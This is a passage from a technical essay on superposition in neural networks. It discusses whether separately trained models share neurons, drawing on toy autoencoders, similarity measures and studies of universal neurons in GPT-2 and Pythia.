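Correlations between features can raise or lower the scores. In the four-feature example, if z2 and z3 correlate at 0.8, R² rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Swapping one feature for the other then makes little difference, and if the two features were identical, the networks would be too. If z1 and z2 correlate at 0.8 instead, the share of b's variance that a can predict falls to 0.30. Network a subtracts z2 from z1, which cancels most of what they have in common, while network b keeps them on separate neurons.

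Differences in strength can have an even larger effect. Suppose z1 has a hundred times the variance of each of the other three features. Linear CKA rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the share of total variance that regression explains rises from 0.5 to 0.97. Both scores now come almost entirely from z1. Regression on a still explains only about a quarter of the variance of b's second neuron, which doesn't carry z1.

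Real features probably differ a lot in strength. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that in networks trained to compute both an easy and a hard feature, the easy one accounted for much more of the variance in activations. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

A later analysis, *Representation biases* (2025), adds that networks can compute the same complex feature in several ways that no linear map connects, because each way discards different information. The activity from such a feature is therefore spread over more dimensions and is less similar between networks trained on the same task. So simple features may raise a similarity score and complex ones may lower it, whether or not the layer is in superposition.

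### Subspaces in trained networks

Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of subspace match before anyone had worked out these effects. They trained image classifiers of two common designs, VGG and ResNet, on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets, with five seeds per experiment. To compare a layer across two networks, they started with all of its neurons in both and removed any neuron that the other network's remaining neurons could not predict to within a tolerance ε. They repeated this until every remaining neuron could be predicted. The score was the share of neurons left.

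In most convolutional layers the subspace match score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and often near the output, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the networks having the same inputs and needing to produce nearly the same outputs. Even there, they found very few small groups of neurons that matched each other. They left open whether the networks had really learned different representations or subspace match was a poor measure.

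The four-feature example shows how such a score could be zero for networks that share every feature. Half the variance of each neuron in b is unexplained, so its distance from a's subspace is 0.71 times its length. With any tolerance below 0.71, the procedure removes every neuron. The procedure does not count partial prediction, so the score would also be zero if the networks had nothing in common. Removing a neuron also shrinks the subspace available for predicting the others, which can lead to more removals.

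Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, raised two objections to the measure. The first was that two networks can produce identical outputs even if their hidden layers do not match. His numerical example contains an error, because the weights he gives do not produce identical outputs, but the point is sound. The four-feature networks illustrate it whenever at most one feature is active.

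Johnson also objected that two subspaces that don't match can still be isomorphic, meaning that some invertible linear map turns one into the other. Isomorphism is a much weaker condition than matching, because any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic. By this standard, a layer that recognises animals would be equivalent to one that recognises typefaces if their dimensions were equal. A useful map has to send each input's activity in one network to the same input's activity in the other, and isomorphism alone does not require that.

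Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time when they measured similarity with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 10.6% with the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis, which gives every direction in the subspace equal weight regardless of its variance.

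The difference comes mostly from how the measures weight directions. Regression weights them by their variance in the layer it predicts, and linear CKA by their variance in both layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks mainly shared the directions with the most variance, and that there were far fewer of these than neurons. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. So networks from different seeds seem to agree on a few high-variance directions and much less on the rest, which is compatible with the low scores Wang and colleagues found.

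Some theory addresses which layers should have the same subspace across runs. One proof shows that, with unlimited data and perfect training, different runs of a classifier or language model should produce the same last hidden layer up to a linear map. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, a 2026 paper, extends this result to earlier layers, which should agree up to a rotation, a reflection or a shift, with an error that depends on how much the rest of the network distorts distances.

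That error may be large under superposition. In the four-feature example, z1 alone and z2 alone produce activations that are 2x apart in network a and 1.41x apart in network b, where x is the strength of the feature. The readout produces outputs 1.41x apart in both networks, so it compresses the distance in network a and preserves it in network b. Two runs can therefore produce the same outputs even though the geometry of their activations differs.

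### What a subspace score can show about features

If linear maps can predict each layer's activations almost perfectly from the other's, that is strong evidence that the two layers carry the same information. Any method for reading features from one layer, linear or not, would then work almost as well on the other after a linear conversion. But this holds only if the fit is good in low-variance directions as well as high-variance ones, and a score pooled over all the variance can't establish that.

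Rare features are the most likely to go unnoticed, and they are also the ones superposition is best suited to storing. A feature that is 1 on one input in twenty and otherwise 0 has a variance of 0.0475, while one that is 1 on one input in ten thousand has a variance of about 0.0001. The common feature has as much variance as 475 of the rare ones, so two layers could differ in hundreds of rare features and still have an R² of 0.99.

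A low score is more ambiguous. An R² of 0.1 could come from two layers of 100 neurons that hold the same 1,000 features in independent random mixtures, or from two layers without superposition, in which each neuron carries one feature and only 10 of the 100 features are shared. Measuring R² for each neuron would distinguish these cases. In the first, the linear map would explain about a tenth of every neuron's variance, while in the second it would explain ten neurons perfectly and the other ninety not at all. But layers that are partly in superposition and share only some of their features could produce almost any pattern in between.

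If there are enough inputs and the map is fitted well, a low score means that the two layers differ by more than a rotation or other invertible linear change of axes.

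## How the seed selects the mixture

In a toy model, we can check directly whether two seeds mixed the same features differently, because the experimenter chooses the features and can read the mixing matrix from the weights. Nobody knows the features of a trained language or image model, so we can't check this directly there. Most of the later work uses a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced.

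### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a smaller layer. Here the input z is a list of F feature values. In the simplest case they are independent, and each is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has N neurons, fewer than F, and in the basic version it is linear. In the notation used so far, the model computes

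h = zA

ẑ = ReLU(hAᵀ + b)

The weights are tied, meaning that the same matrix A carries the features into the neurons and back out again. The model therefore reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it. The vector b holds one bias per feature. Training minimises

loss = the average over inputs of the sum of importance(i) × (z_i − ẑ_i)² for i = 1 to F

where the experimenter chooses the importances to set how much an error on each feature counts.

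Substituting the first equation into the second gives ẑ = ReLU(zAAᵀ + b), so the output depends on A only through the Gram matrix AAᵀ. Suppose that only feature j is active and the biases are zero. The readout for any other feature i is then the ReLU of z_j times the dot product of their directions. The ReLU correctly sets this readout to zero when the dot product is negative, but a positive dot product gives a nonzero readout for an inactive feature unless a negative bias is added to cancel it. This pushes the directions apart, and Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting arrangement to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves.

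They trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The features sorted themselves into small groups with regular shapes:

| Shape of the group | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair (opposite directions) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
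| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different groups lie at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own group. In the earlier examples, the three features at 120 degrees form a triangle, and the neurons z1 − z2 and z3 − z4 hold two antipodal pairs. The trained models used antipodal pairs over a wider range of sparsity than any other arrangement. Elhage and colleagues suspect that geometry this tidy is at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

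### Rotating the solution

Because the output depends only on AAᵀ, we can multiply A by any orthogonal matrix O, which rotates or reflects the hidden layer, without changing anything the model does:

(AO)(AO)ᵀ = AOOᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

Every solution therefore belongs to a continuous family of solutions with exactly the same loss, and their neurons can look completely different. Plain gradient descent does not favour any member of the family, because rotating the initial weights rotates every later step of training, and the final solution, by the same amount. Initial weights drawn independently from the same normal distribution are equally likely to point in any direction, so the seed sets the orientation at random. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately, such as Adam, break this symmetry somewhat. Elhage and colleagues had to rotate their solutions into a common orientation before they could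 compare them.

This is certainly a way for the seed to decide what each neuron carries, but linear neurons without superposition have the same freedom.

A ReLU on the hidden layer removes most of this freedom. Suppose one feature produces the activations (x, 0) and another produces (0, x). After a 45-degree rotation, these become (0.71x, 0.71x) and (−0.71x, 0.71x). A ReLU leaves the first unchanged but changes the second to (0, 0.71x), so the rotated model no longer behaves like the original.

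However, a ReLU constrains the solution only if some of its inputs are negative. Elhage and colleagues found that when a model is trained only to reproduce its input, training keeps the hidden ReLU from having an effect where possible. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes all the biases positive, which keeps the ReLU's inputs positive, so it leaves them unchanged. Without a bias but with enough features, the sum of many features has much the same effect. When they instead trained a model to output the absolute value of each feature, which it cannot do without the hidden ReLU, features lined up with neurons. Layers in real networks have to compute new features as well as store old ones, so they are probably closer to the absolute-value model.

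### Counting the mixtures

Even when the ReLU fixes the axes, it does not determine which features share a neuron. A model with ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons can give each feature a different pair of neurons, because five neurons form ten pairs. Each feature could have a weight of 0.71 on its own pair and −0.71 on the other three neurons.

If only one feature is active, with strength x, the hidden ReLU leaves 0.71x on its two neurons and zero elsewhere. With tied weights, the readouts are then:

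| Feature being read | Readout before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| The active feature | 0.5x + 0.5x = x | x |
| A feature sharing one neuron with it | 0.5x − 0.5x = 0 | 0 |
| A feature sharing no neuron with it | −0.5x − 0.5x = −x | 0 |

The model recovers the active feature exactly, and each neuron responds to four features. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign the features to pairs of neurons, or 30,240 if we ignore the order of the neurons. If the features are interchangeable, all of these arrangements have the same expected loss. If two neurons from different arrangements share two of their four features, they correlate at about 0.5.

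Antipodal pairs are easier to count. Suppose that ten linear neurons carry 20 features, two per neuron with opposite signs. The first feature can have any of 19 partners, the next unpaired feature any of 17, and so on. The number of ways to form the pairs is

19 × 17 × 15 × … × 3 × 1 = 654,729,075

If two seeds each pick one of these at random, any given pair in the first network also occurs in the second with probability 1/19. On average, the networks have 10/19 (about 0.53) pairs in common out of ten, and 59% of the time they have none. In a larger layer, with 2,000 features in 1,000 pairs, we would expect only about one neuron in 2,000 to have the same pair of features in both networks.

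All of this relies on the features being interchangeable, meaning equally important, equally frequent and independent. Swapping two such features leaves the expected loss unchanged, so relabelling the features of any solution gives another equally good solution. If the initial weights for every feature come from the same distribution, training is equally likely to end at any of the relabelled solutions. Symmetry alone therefore guarantees two premises of the argument, that many mixtures are equally good and that the seed picks among them, but only for interchangeable features.

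### Comparing two seeds

Longon and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained models with 8, 16 and 32 hidden ReLU neurons, two at each size from different seeds, on about ten million synthetic inputs. The inputs had 64 independent features, each active 10% of the time, with importances that fell gradually from 1 to about 0.11.

To find the features that both models stored, the researchers measured the length of each feature's row in each model's mixing matrix, which is about 1 for a stored feature and clearly lower for a dropped one. They counted a feature as shared if the product of its lengths in the two models was at least 1, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Using only the shared features, they compared the columns of the two matrices to find each neuron's best match in the other model. For almost all neurons, the best correlation was below 0.5.

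This is direct evidence that two seeds can store the same features in different mixtures, at least for 32 neurons, where both models stored nearly all 64 features. At 8 neurons, the two models shared few features, so much of their disagreement may be over what to store. (The strict threshold may exaggerate this, since a feature with a length of 0.99 in both models would not count as shared.)

The result doesn't show that the mixtures are unrelated. If the columns were random lists of 64 weights, the best match among 32 candidates would typically be about 0.26, so a best match just below 0.5 would be well above chance. With only one pair of models at each size, we also can't tell how much the matches vary from pair to pair.

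A more technical problem is that the model, as Longon and colleagues write it, has a ReLU on the hidden layer but none on the output. With a linear output, 32 neurons can reconstruct at most 32 directions of variation, however they encode the input. The loss is lowest when each of the 32 most important features gets one neuron and the rest are dropped. Every seed that reached this solution would have the same neurons in a different order. Since both 32-neuron models stored nearly all the features, either they had an output ReLU that the formula omits or training ended well short of the best solution. The first seems more likely, because Longon and colleagues say they followed the method of Elhage and colleagues. If it was the second, the models differ because training stopped at different suboptimal solutions, not because the seeds led to different but equally good mixtures.

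Rotation may also account for some of the mismatch. These models only had to reproduce their input, the task on which Elhage and colleagues saw models avoid the hidden ReLU. To the extent that the two models here also avoided it, they could differ by a rotation as well as by which features they group together.

Elhage and colleagues studied a similar model with five neurons and ten features of unequal importance. Because these small models were hard to optimise, they trained 1,000 seeds for each setting and showed only the one with the lowest loss. This is reasonable for studying the best solution, but it hides the variation between seeds. They do report that typical solutions were often similar to the best one, which suggests that the seed may matter less once features differ in importance.

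### When features are not interchangeable

Real features differ in importance and frequency, and many tend to occur together or exclude each other. The training data are the same for every seed, so these properties could steer all seeds towards the same mixture.

Antipodal pairs allow us to work out which differences matter. Let each feature be either 0 or 1. If both features in a pair are present, they cancel and the model misses both. The expected loss of a whole pairing is then

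loss = the sum, over all pairs (i, j), of P(i and j both present) × (importance(i) + importance(j))

If the features are independent and each is present with probability p, the first factor is always p². Since every feature belongs to exactly one pair, the sum is p² times the total importance of all the features, however we pair them. So unequal importance alone does not favour one pairing over another, as long as all the features are stored in pairs. (It does affect which features have to share a neuron.) The independent, equally frequent features that Longon and colleagues used were therefore close to the most favourable case for seed-dependence, despite their unequal importances.

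Frequency does affect which features share a neuron. Suppose that two of four equally important features are present on 10% of inputs and the other two on 1%. If the common features share one neuron and the rare ones share another, the expected loss is 0.0202. Pairing each common feature with a rare one lowers it to 0.004. There are two equally good ways to do that, so the data rule out one of the three pairings, and the seed determines which of the other two the network learns.

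The formula depends directly on how often features occur together. Two features that never occur together can share a neuron without interfering, while two that always do interfere the most. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their trained models. Features that excluded each other tended to end up in opposite directions, and features that occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room. If there wasn't, the model placed them side by side, and with even less room it merged them and stored only their shared component.

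How much this helps two seeds to agree depends on how specific the constraints are. For the 20 features in ten pairs:

| Constraint from the data | Possible pairings | Average number of pairs shared | Average score, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654,729,075 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Two sets of ten, with no pairs inside a set | 3,628,800 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Five sets of four, with pairs only inside a set | 243 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
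| Ten sets of two, with pairs only inside a set | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The second row might describe features of animals and features of buildings, where features within each set often appear together. This co-occurrence rules out more than 99% of the pairings, but the average score hardly changes. The neurons would match only if the data determined a particular partner for most features.

Even then, training would have to find the best pairing. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions. Most runs seemed to move towards an octahedron in which every feature is opposite one from the other set, but they got there by a few different paths. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the path depends on which arrangement the model is closest to partway through training.

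### Mixtures learned from real text

The correlations in these experiments are simple and artificial. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used correlations from real text while keeping the features known. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained the same kind of autoencoder, with a linear hidden layer and a ReLU on the output, to compress and reconstruct these inputs.

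With 200 hidden dimensions, words clustered by meaning into groups such as sports and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" near their usual months.

Prieto and colleagues explain this by noting that interference between correlated features can be useful. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be present too, so an overlap between their directions moves the readout for "Christmas" the right way. This arrangement also reduces the weight decay penalty, because storing each of F features at full strength takes a total squared weight of about F, while projecting onto the N main directions of variation takes only N.

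Correlated features don't always end up close together. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, the features lay on a circle when there were fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions they formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve each had its own direction. So the data's effect on the mixture depends on how many dimensions the layer has relative to the number of features, which, like the data, is the same for every seed.

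The experiments with real text show that the data can determine which features overlap. Two seeds could still produce different neurons, because the hidden layer is linear and the whole circle of months can be rotated freely.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) directly compared separately trained models in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give the wrong answer. In their toy task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the model must pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. The directions for different classes therefore overlap, and an attack can exploit the overlaps. For example, if a model compresses seven classes into two dimensions, slightly increasing the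 evidence for a third class can change the model's answer from the right class to a wrong one.

The overlaps between classes determine which changes work, so an attack designed for one model should work on another only if the two have similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations between inputs and found that the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature geometries converged. This suggests that training runs can reach almost unrelated mixtures or nearly identical ones, depending on the data. Like the months experiment, though, this result concerns the overlaps between features and provides little evidence about individual neurons, because rotating the hidden layer of either model would leave the attacks and their success rate unchanged.

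### Overlaps that recur across language models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about real language models. They looked for features that are unrelated in meaning but overlap in more than one model. They compared Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, two small models from different families, using existing sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents each.

Every latent has a direction in the model's activation space, and the cosine between two directions in the same layer measured how much they interfere. To measure how related two latents are in meaning, a language model wrote a short description of each, and an embedding model converted the descriptions into vectors that could be compared. Gong and colleagues then selected pairs of latents that met three conditions:

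- The cosine between their directions was above 0.4.
- The similarity of their descriptions was below 0.2.
- The other model had a pair with similar descriptions, with a similarity above 0.5.

This gave 459,229 pairs. One overlap that recurred in more than two models was between locations and data types in programming languages.

They also checked whether the paired features were unrelated by asking two other language models to look for a connection. At least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of the pairs, although the two often disagreed about which pairs were connected. In a second test, they showed one of these models 3,800 overlapping pairs, each next to a pair that was about as similar in meaning but hardly overlapped. It judged the overlapping pair more closely related 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the overlaps seem to follow associations between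 features to some extent, as we would expect if co-occurrence influences the mixture, but most remain unexplained.

If these overlaps are widely shared, text that activates one feature should make other models more likely to produce words linked to the unrelated feature it overlaps with. Gong and colleagues tested this by adding such text to the prompts of larger models and counting how often words of the target type entered the 30 likeliest next words. Location words did so 20.8% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 18.2% for random text, and 28.2% compared with 24.5% in the 70-billion-parameter version. For colours, the text had no significant effect in any of the three larger models. They considered three of the eight types of word to transfer well.

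Gong and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that "Superposition in large language models is NOT random". That seems too strong. The transfer effects are small and uneven, and the number of shared pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many would arise by chance. A dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 537 million pairs, so loose similarities between descriptions could produce many apparent matches by chance. Sparse autoencoders also don't reliably identify a model's features, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the latents change with the autoencoder's training settings.

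If the result holds up, it is in one way more striking than agreement between seeds would be, because the two models differ in much more than their initial weights. But it concerns the directions of latents, and Gong and colleagues did not match neurons between models. They studied individual neurons, including some connected to more than 500 features, by amplifying or suppressing them within one model. Their results are therefore compatible with two models having many of the same overlaps and hardly any of the same neurons.

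### From shared overlaps to shared neurons

Suppose the data determined every overlap, so that two seeds had identical Gram matrices. Their mixing matrices could then differ only by a rotation or reflection, and a linear map would convert one layer's activations exactly into the other's. If the hidden ReLUs also ruled out rotation, the neurons would match too, including the polysemantic ones. Longon and colleagues allow for this possibility, noting evidence that some neurons respond similarly across models and that such neurons need not be interpretable, so networks may be converging on similar mixtures.

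In trained networks, the data doesn't seem to come close to dictating the mixtures. The image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues compared agreed across seeds on a few high-variance directions and much less on the rest. We would expect roughly this pattern if co-occurrence determines how common, strongly correlated features are arranged and the seed determines how the many rare ones are arranged, though it could also mean that the networks learned different rare features. In the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues trained from different seeds, only about 1% to 4% of neurons had a close match. If the data dictated the mixtures and the ReLU-like nonlinearity fixed the axes, most polysemantic neurons should have had a close match.

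A better test would give several networks the same realistically correlated features and a task that needs the hidden ReLU, then compare both their Gram matrices and their neurons. This would separate the effects of the data, rotation and the seed, which the existing experiments mostly conflate. Until then, most plausibly, the data narrow the range of possible mixtures considerably, but usually not enough to make individual neurons match.

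## Which neurons should still match

Even in a layer with more features than neurons, some neurons can carry one feature each. If the same features get their own neurons in every training run, those neurons should match across runs, even though most others do not. Researchers can test this prediction on trained networks.

### When a feature gets its own dimension

Elhage and colleagues studied this with the smallest version of their toy autoencoder, which has two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were present from every input to one input in a hundred. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others.

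The model either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension and ignored the first, or stored both in opposite directions. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt, so Elhage and colleagues call the map of them a phase diagram. When they calculated the loss of each arrangement directly, they got much the same map.

We can derive a simplified version by hand. Let each feature be either 0 or 1. The first is present with probability p and has importance I, and the second is present with probability q and has importance J. If the neuron carries only the first feature, the expected loss is qJ. If the two share the neuron with opposite signs, the model misses both whenever both are present, so the expected loss is pq(I + J). Sharing is better if

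p(I + J) < J

The second feature's frequency has dropped out, because it scales both the benefit of storing that feature and the cost of collisions. Rearranging, the first feature keeps the neuron to itself if

I / J > (1 − p) / p

A feature present on 20% of inputs has to be more than 4 times as important as the feature that would join it. The threshold rises to 19 times for a feature present on 5% of inputs, and 999 times for one present on 0.1%. These thresholds assume that ignoring the first feature would not be even better.

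If both features are equally frequent, the second feature's fate is:

| Each feature present on | Second a tenth as important | Equally important | Second ten times as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of inputs | Ignored | Either feature may be ignored | Own dimension |
| 20% of inputs | Ignored | Shared | Own dimension |
| 5% of inputs | Shared | Shared | Shared |

In the actual experiment, features took any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the error from collisions. For rare features, this roughly doubles the importance ratios at the boundary, but the pattern is the same.

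With many features and neurons, an extra feature does the least harm when it shares a neuron with a feature that is rare or unimportant. Neurons with frequent, important features should therefore be the last to be shared. Elhage and colleagues saw this in larger toy models. As they made the features sparser, superposition began with the least important ones and only gradually reached the most important.

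### From dimensions to matching neurons

A feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. The hidden layer in the phase diagram is linear, so rotating it can spread a dedicated dimension over many neurons. A dedicated neuron also requires privileged axes. Elhage and colleagues found such neurons in their models with a hidden ReLU, sometimes alongside polysemantic ones in the same model. One model was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, and each feature was 20% less important than the one before. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

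Even then, networks trained from two different seeds might not represent the same features. Suppose a layer has 50 neurons and there are 100 equally important features, all so frequent that making them share neurons wouldn't reduce the loss. Each network represents 50 features and ignores the rest, so on average only half of one network's neurons have a counterpart in the other, although every neuron is monosemantic. For the neurons to match, some features have to be clearly more valuable than others. How valuable each feature is depends largely on the training data and the task, which are the same for every seed.

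Two neurons can match across networks even if each also responds to other features. If one feature accounts for a fraction u of the variance of each neuron, and the rest comes from features the two neurons do not have in common, their correlation is √u × √u = u. To correlate at 0.8, both neurons must get 80% of their variance from the shared feature.

This condition is weaker than it sounds, because rare features contribute little variance. If a neuron responds with equal weight to one feature present on one input in twenty and a hundred others each present on one input in ten thousand, the common feature accounts for about 83% of its variance. Two such neurons that share the common feature would correlate at about 0.83 even if they shared none of the rare ones. Elhage and colleagues found milder cases in their absolute-value model, where many neurons had one primary feature with a large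 weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights.

The argument therefore predicts that:

- Neurons match only where the axes are privileged.
- One feature dominates the activity of each matching neuron.
- That feature is more important or more frequent than most.
- A larger share of neurons match in layers with fewer features per neuron.

A polysemantic neuron that matched would be evidence against this account, unless the data made every seed group the same features together.

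### The test on GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues provide the most direct test. They recorded neuron activations in five seeds of each GPT-2 model on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They compared each neuron in one model with every neuron in all layers of the other four. This meant nearly ten billion correlations for each pair of GPT2-medium models. They define a neuron's excess correlation as the amount by which its best match exceeds the rotated baseline. They use a threshold of 0.5, which they say has no principled basis.

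They repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M, a small model from another family:

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |

(The paper also gives the share for GPT2-medium as 1.23%, which does not quite agree with its own count.)

The matches were fairly consistent across models. For the universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the best correlation in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. If the matches arose because two seeds happened to form the same mixture, we would expect a neuron to match in one model but not in the others. Averaging over four models favours consistent neurons, but the small gap suggests that something common to all the seeds produces these matches.

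The universal neurons also looked the way monosemantic neurons should. Gurnee and colleagues found that their pre-activations, the values that enter the nonlinearity, were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as we would expect if each neuron responds to one uncommon feature. Their biases were strongly negative, which keeps a neuron inactive when its input is weak. They also had large weights, which training penalised, so these neurons presumably do something useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

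Universal neurons were active less often than others in the same layer. This can be consistent with the prediction about frequent features, because a pure neuron, which responds to only one feature, can be active less often than a mixed neuron even if its feature is more common than any of the mixed neuron's. For example, a pure neuron for a feature present on 5% of inputs is active 5% of the time, while a neuron that responds to any of a hundred independent features, each present on 1% of inputs, is active 63% of the time.

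Many universal neurons had simple interpretations. Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests to find them. Each test measured how well a label, such as "contains a digit", explained the variance in a neuron's activation. The most common type of universal neuron responded to a single word or word piece. Others responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a part of speech or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

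### How mixed the other neurons are

The pre-activations of the other neurons mostly had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the values for a Gaussian distribution. (Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are.) A sum of many independent features tends towards a Gaussian, so this is what we would expect of mixtures. But it takes a lot of mixing to get there. For a neuron that adds up n independent features with equal weights, each present on 5% of inputs:

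| Features in the neuron | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 18 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Opposite signs would reduce the skewness faster but do not affect the kurtosis. Rarer features need even more mixing. If each is present on one input in a thousand, a neuron that mixes a hundred of them still has a kurtosis of about 13.

A typical GPT-2 neuron therefore seems to respond to a very large number of features, or to features that are present most of the time, unlike the neurons in the toy examples, which carry two to four sparse features. This is compatible with superposition and would explain why most correlations fall so far below the threshold. But we would see the same pattern if most neurons had no particular relationship to sparse features.

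However, a neuron's output could be much more selective than its pre-activation. Thousands of feature directions can overlap slightly with the neuron's input weights, but the bias and nonlinearity may then remove most of their effect.

### What selecting by correlation leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons for their high correlations and then examined them. This method can show that matching neurons tend to look monosemantic. The superposition argument also requires that monosemantic neurons tend to match, and that they match because they are monosemantic.

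Importance could explain both properties. An important feature may get its own neuron, and training may also treat it similarly in every seed for other reasons, such as learning it early. The neurons that respond to single tokens are mostly in the first two layers, close to an input that is identical for every seed. They might match because their features are simple and easy to reach. (The image classifiers that Li and colleagues compared are ambiguous in the same way. Far more neurons matched in the first layer than in the deeper ones, but early layers may both have fewer features per neuron and be closer to the input.)

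The measure may also miss some neurons that match across networks. Suppose that one feature accounts for a quarter of a layer's variance, and that both networks have a neuron that represents only that feature. A typical randomly rotated neuron would correlate with the feature at about 0.5, and the best of several thousand would have a higher correlation. Even a perfect match would therefore have an excess correlation below 0.5 and would not count as universal. The test can only find neurons whose activity is distinctive within their layer, which probably makes monosemantic neurons for uncommon features easier to find than neurons for dense ones.

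A label can fit a neuron even if the neuron also responds to other features. In the example with 101 features, a label for the common one would explain 83% of the variance, so most of the neuron's activity would seem to have a single cause.

To separate these explanations, researchers could sort neurons by purity, then compare the match rates of pure and mixed neurons in the same layer that respond to similarly common features. A better test would change the amount of superposition. Elhage and colleagues removed it from their toy models by penalising the total activation of the hidden layer. If the same penalty made more neurons match across seeds in a language model, this would support the argument, but not conclusively, because the penalty also favours features that line up with neurons, apart from its effect on superposition.

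### Near-duplicates

Some findings fit the argument less well. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to be near-duplicates of others in the same model. They found 105 neurons for the token that marks the beginning of a text, and several groups that responded to the same word. If neurons are so scarce that thousands of features have to share them, using several neurons for one feature seems wasteful.

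They suggest several explanations. Weight decay might favor spreading a computation over several neurons. But for a ReLU neuron, this advantage disappears if the network can rescale its weights. A neuron with input and output weights each of length 1 has a total squared weight of 2. Two copies with weights of length 0.71 together compute the same thing with the same total. GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of the ReLU, so some advantage may remain. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would be a natural reason for keeping spare copies, but in these models it acted on the layer's output, not on single neurons.

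Two other suggestions are more promising. The copies might make independent errors, which average out when the next layer adds their outputs. Or they might respond to the same common feature but to different sets of rare ones, as in the example with 101 features. Gurnee and colleagues take it as evidence for these two explanations that very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights. If the copies differ in their rare features, the duplicates are compatible with superposition, but many "universal" neurons would then not be monosemantic.

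In either case, the 1,253 universal neurons represent fewer than 1,253 features. If networks often use several neurons for one feature, the simple picture in which each neuron is used where it reduces the loss most is also incomplete.

### The GPT2-small outlier

The share of universal neurons in GPT2-small is more than three times as high as in GPT2-medium. Size alone cannot explain this difference, although Gurnee and colleagues consider the possibility that larger models have proportionally fewer universal neurons. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small, but its share is as low as GPT2-medium's.

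No single difference in training can explain the shares of universal neurons in all three models either. Pythia-160M was trained on the Pile without dropout, while both GPT-2 models were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with dropout. These differences could explain why Pythia-160M has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT2-small, but not why GPT2-medium does. Size may lower the share in GPT2-medium while something else lowers it in Pythia-160M. For example, the Pile may contain a greater variety of features, which would put more of them on each neuron. That would fit the superposition argument, but it is only a guess without a way to count features.

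The measurement might also create the difference. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that subtracting a chance level from the best score over many comparisons can reverse a trend with model size if the chance level grows quickly enough. In the LLaMA-1 language models, this kind of correction turned a trend of 0.68 in one similarity score into −0.85. Excess correlation also subtracts one maximum from another, so a higher baseline in larger models could make their neurons seem less universal. But a baseline that rises with size also fails to explain why Gurnee and colleagues found almost identical distributions of raw, baseline and excess correlations in Pythia-160M and GPT2-medium, which differ in size.

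GPT2-small also had more neurons with similar weights than the other two models. Its unusually high share may therefore partly reflect more copies of the same features.

### Universal neurons during training

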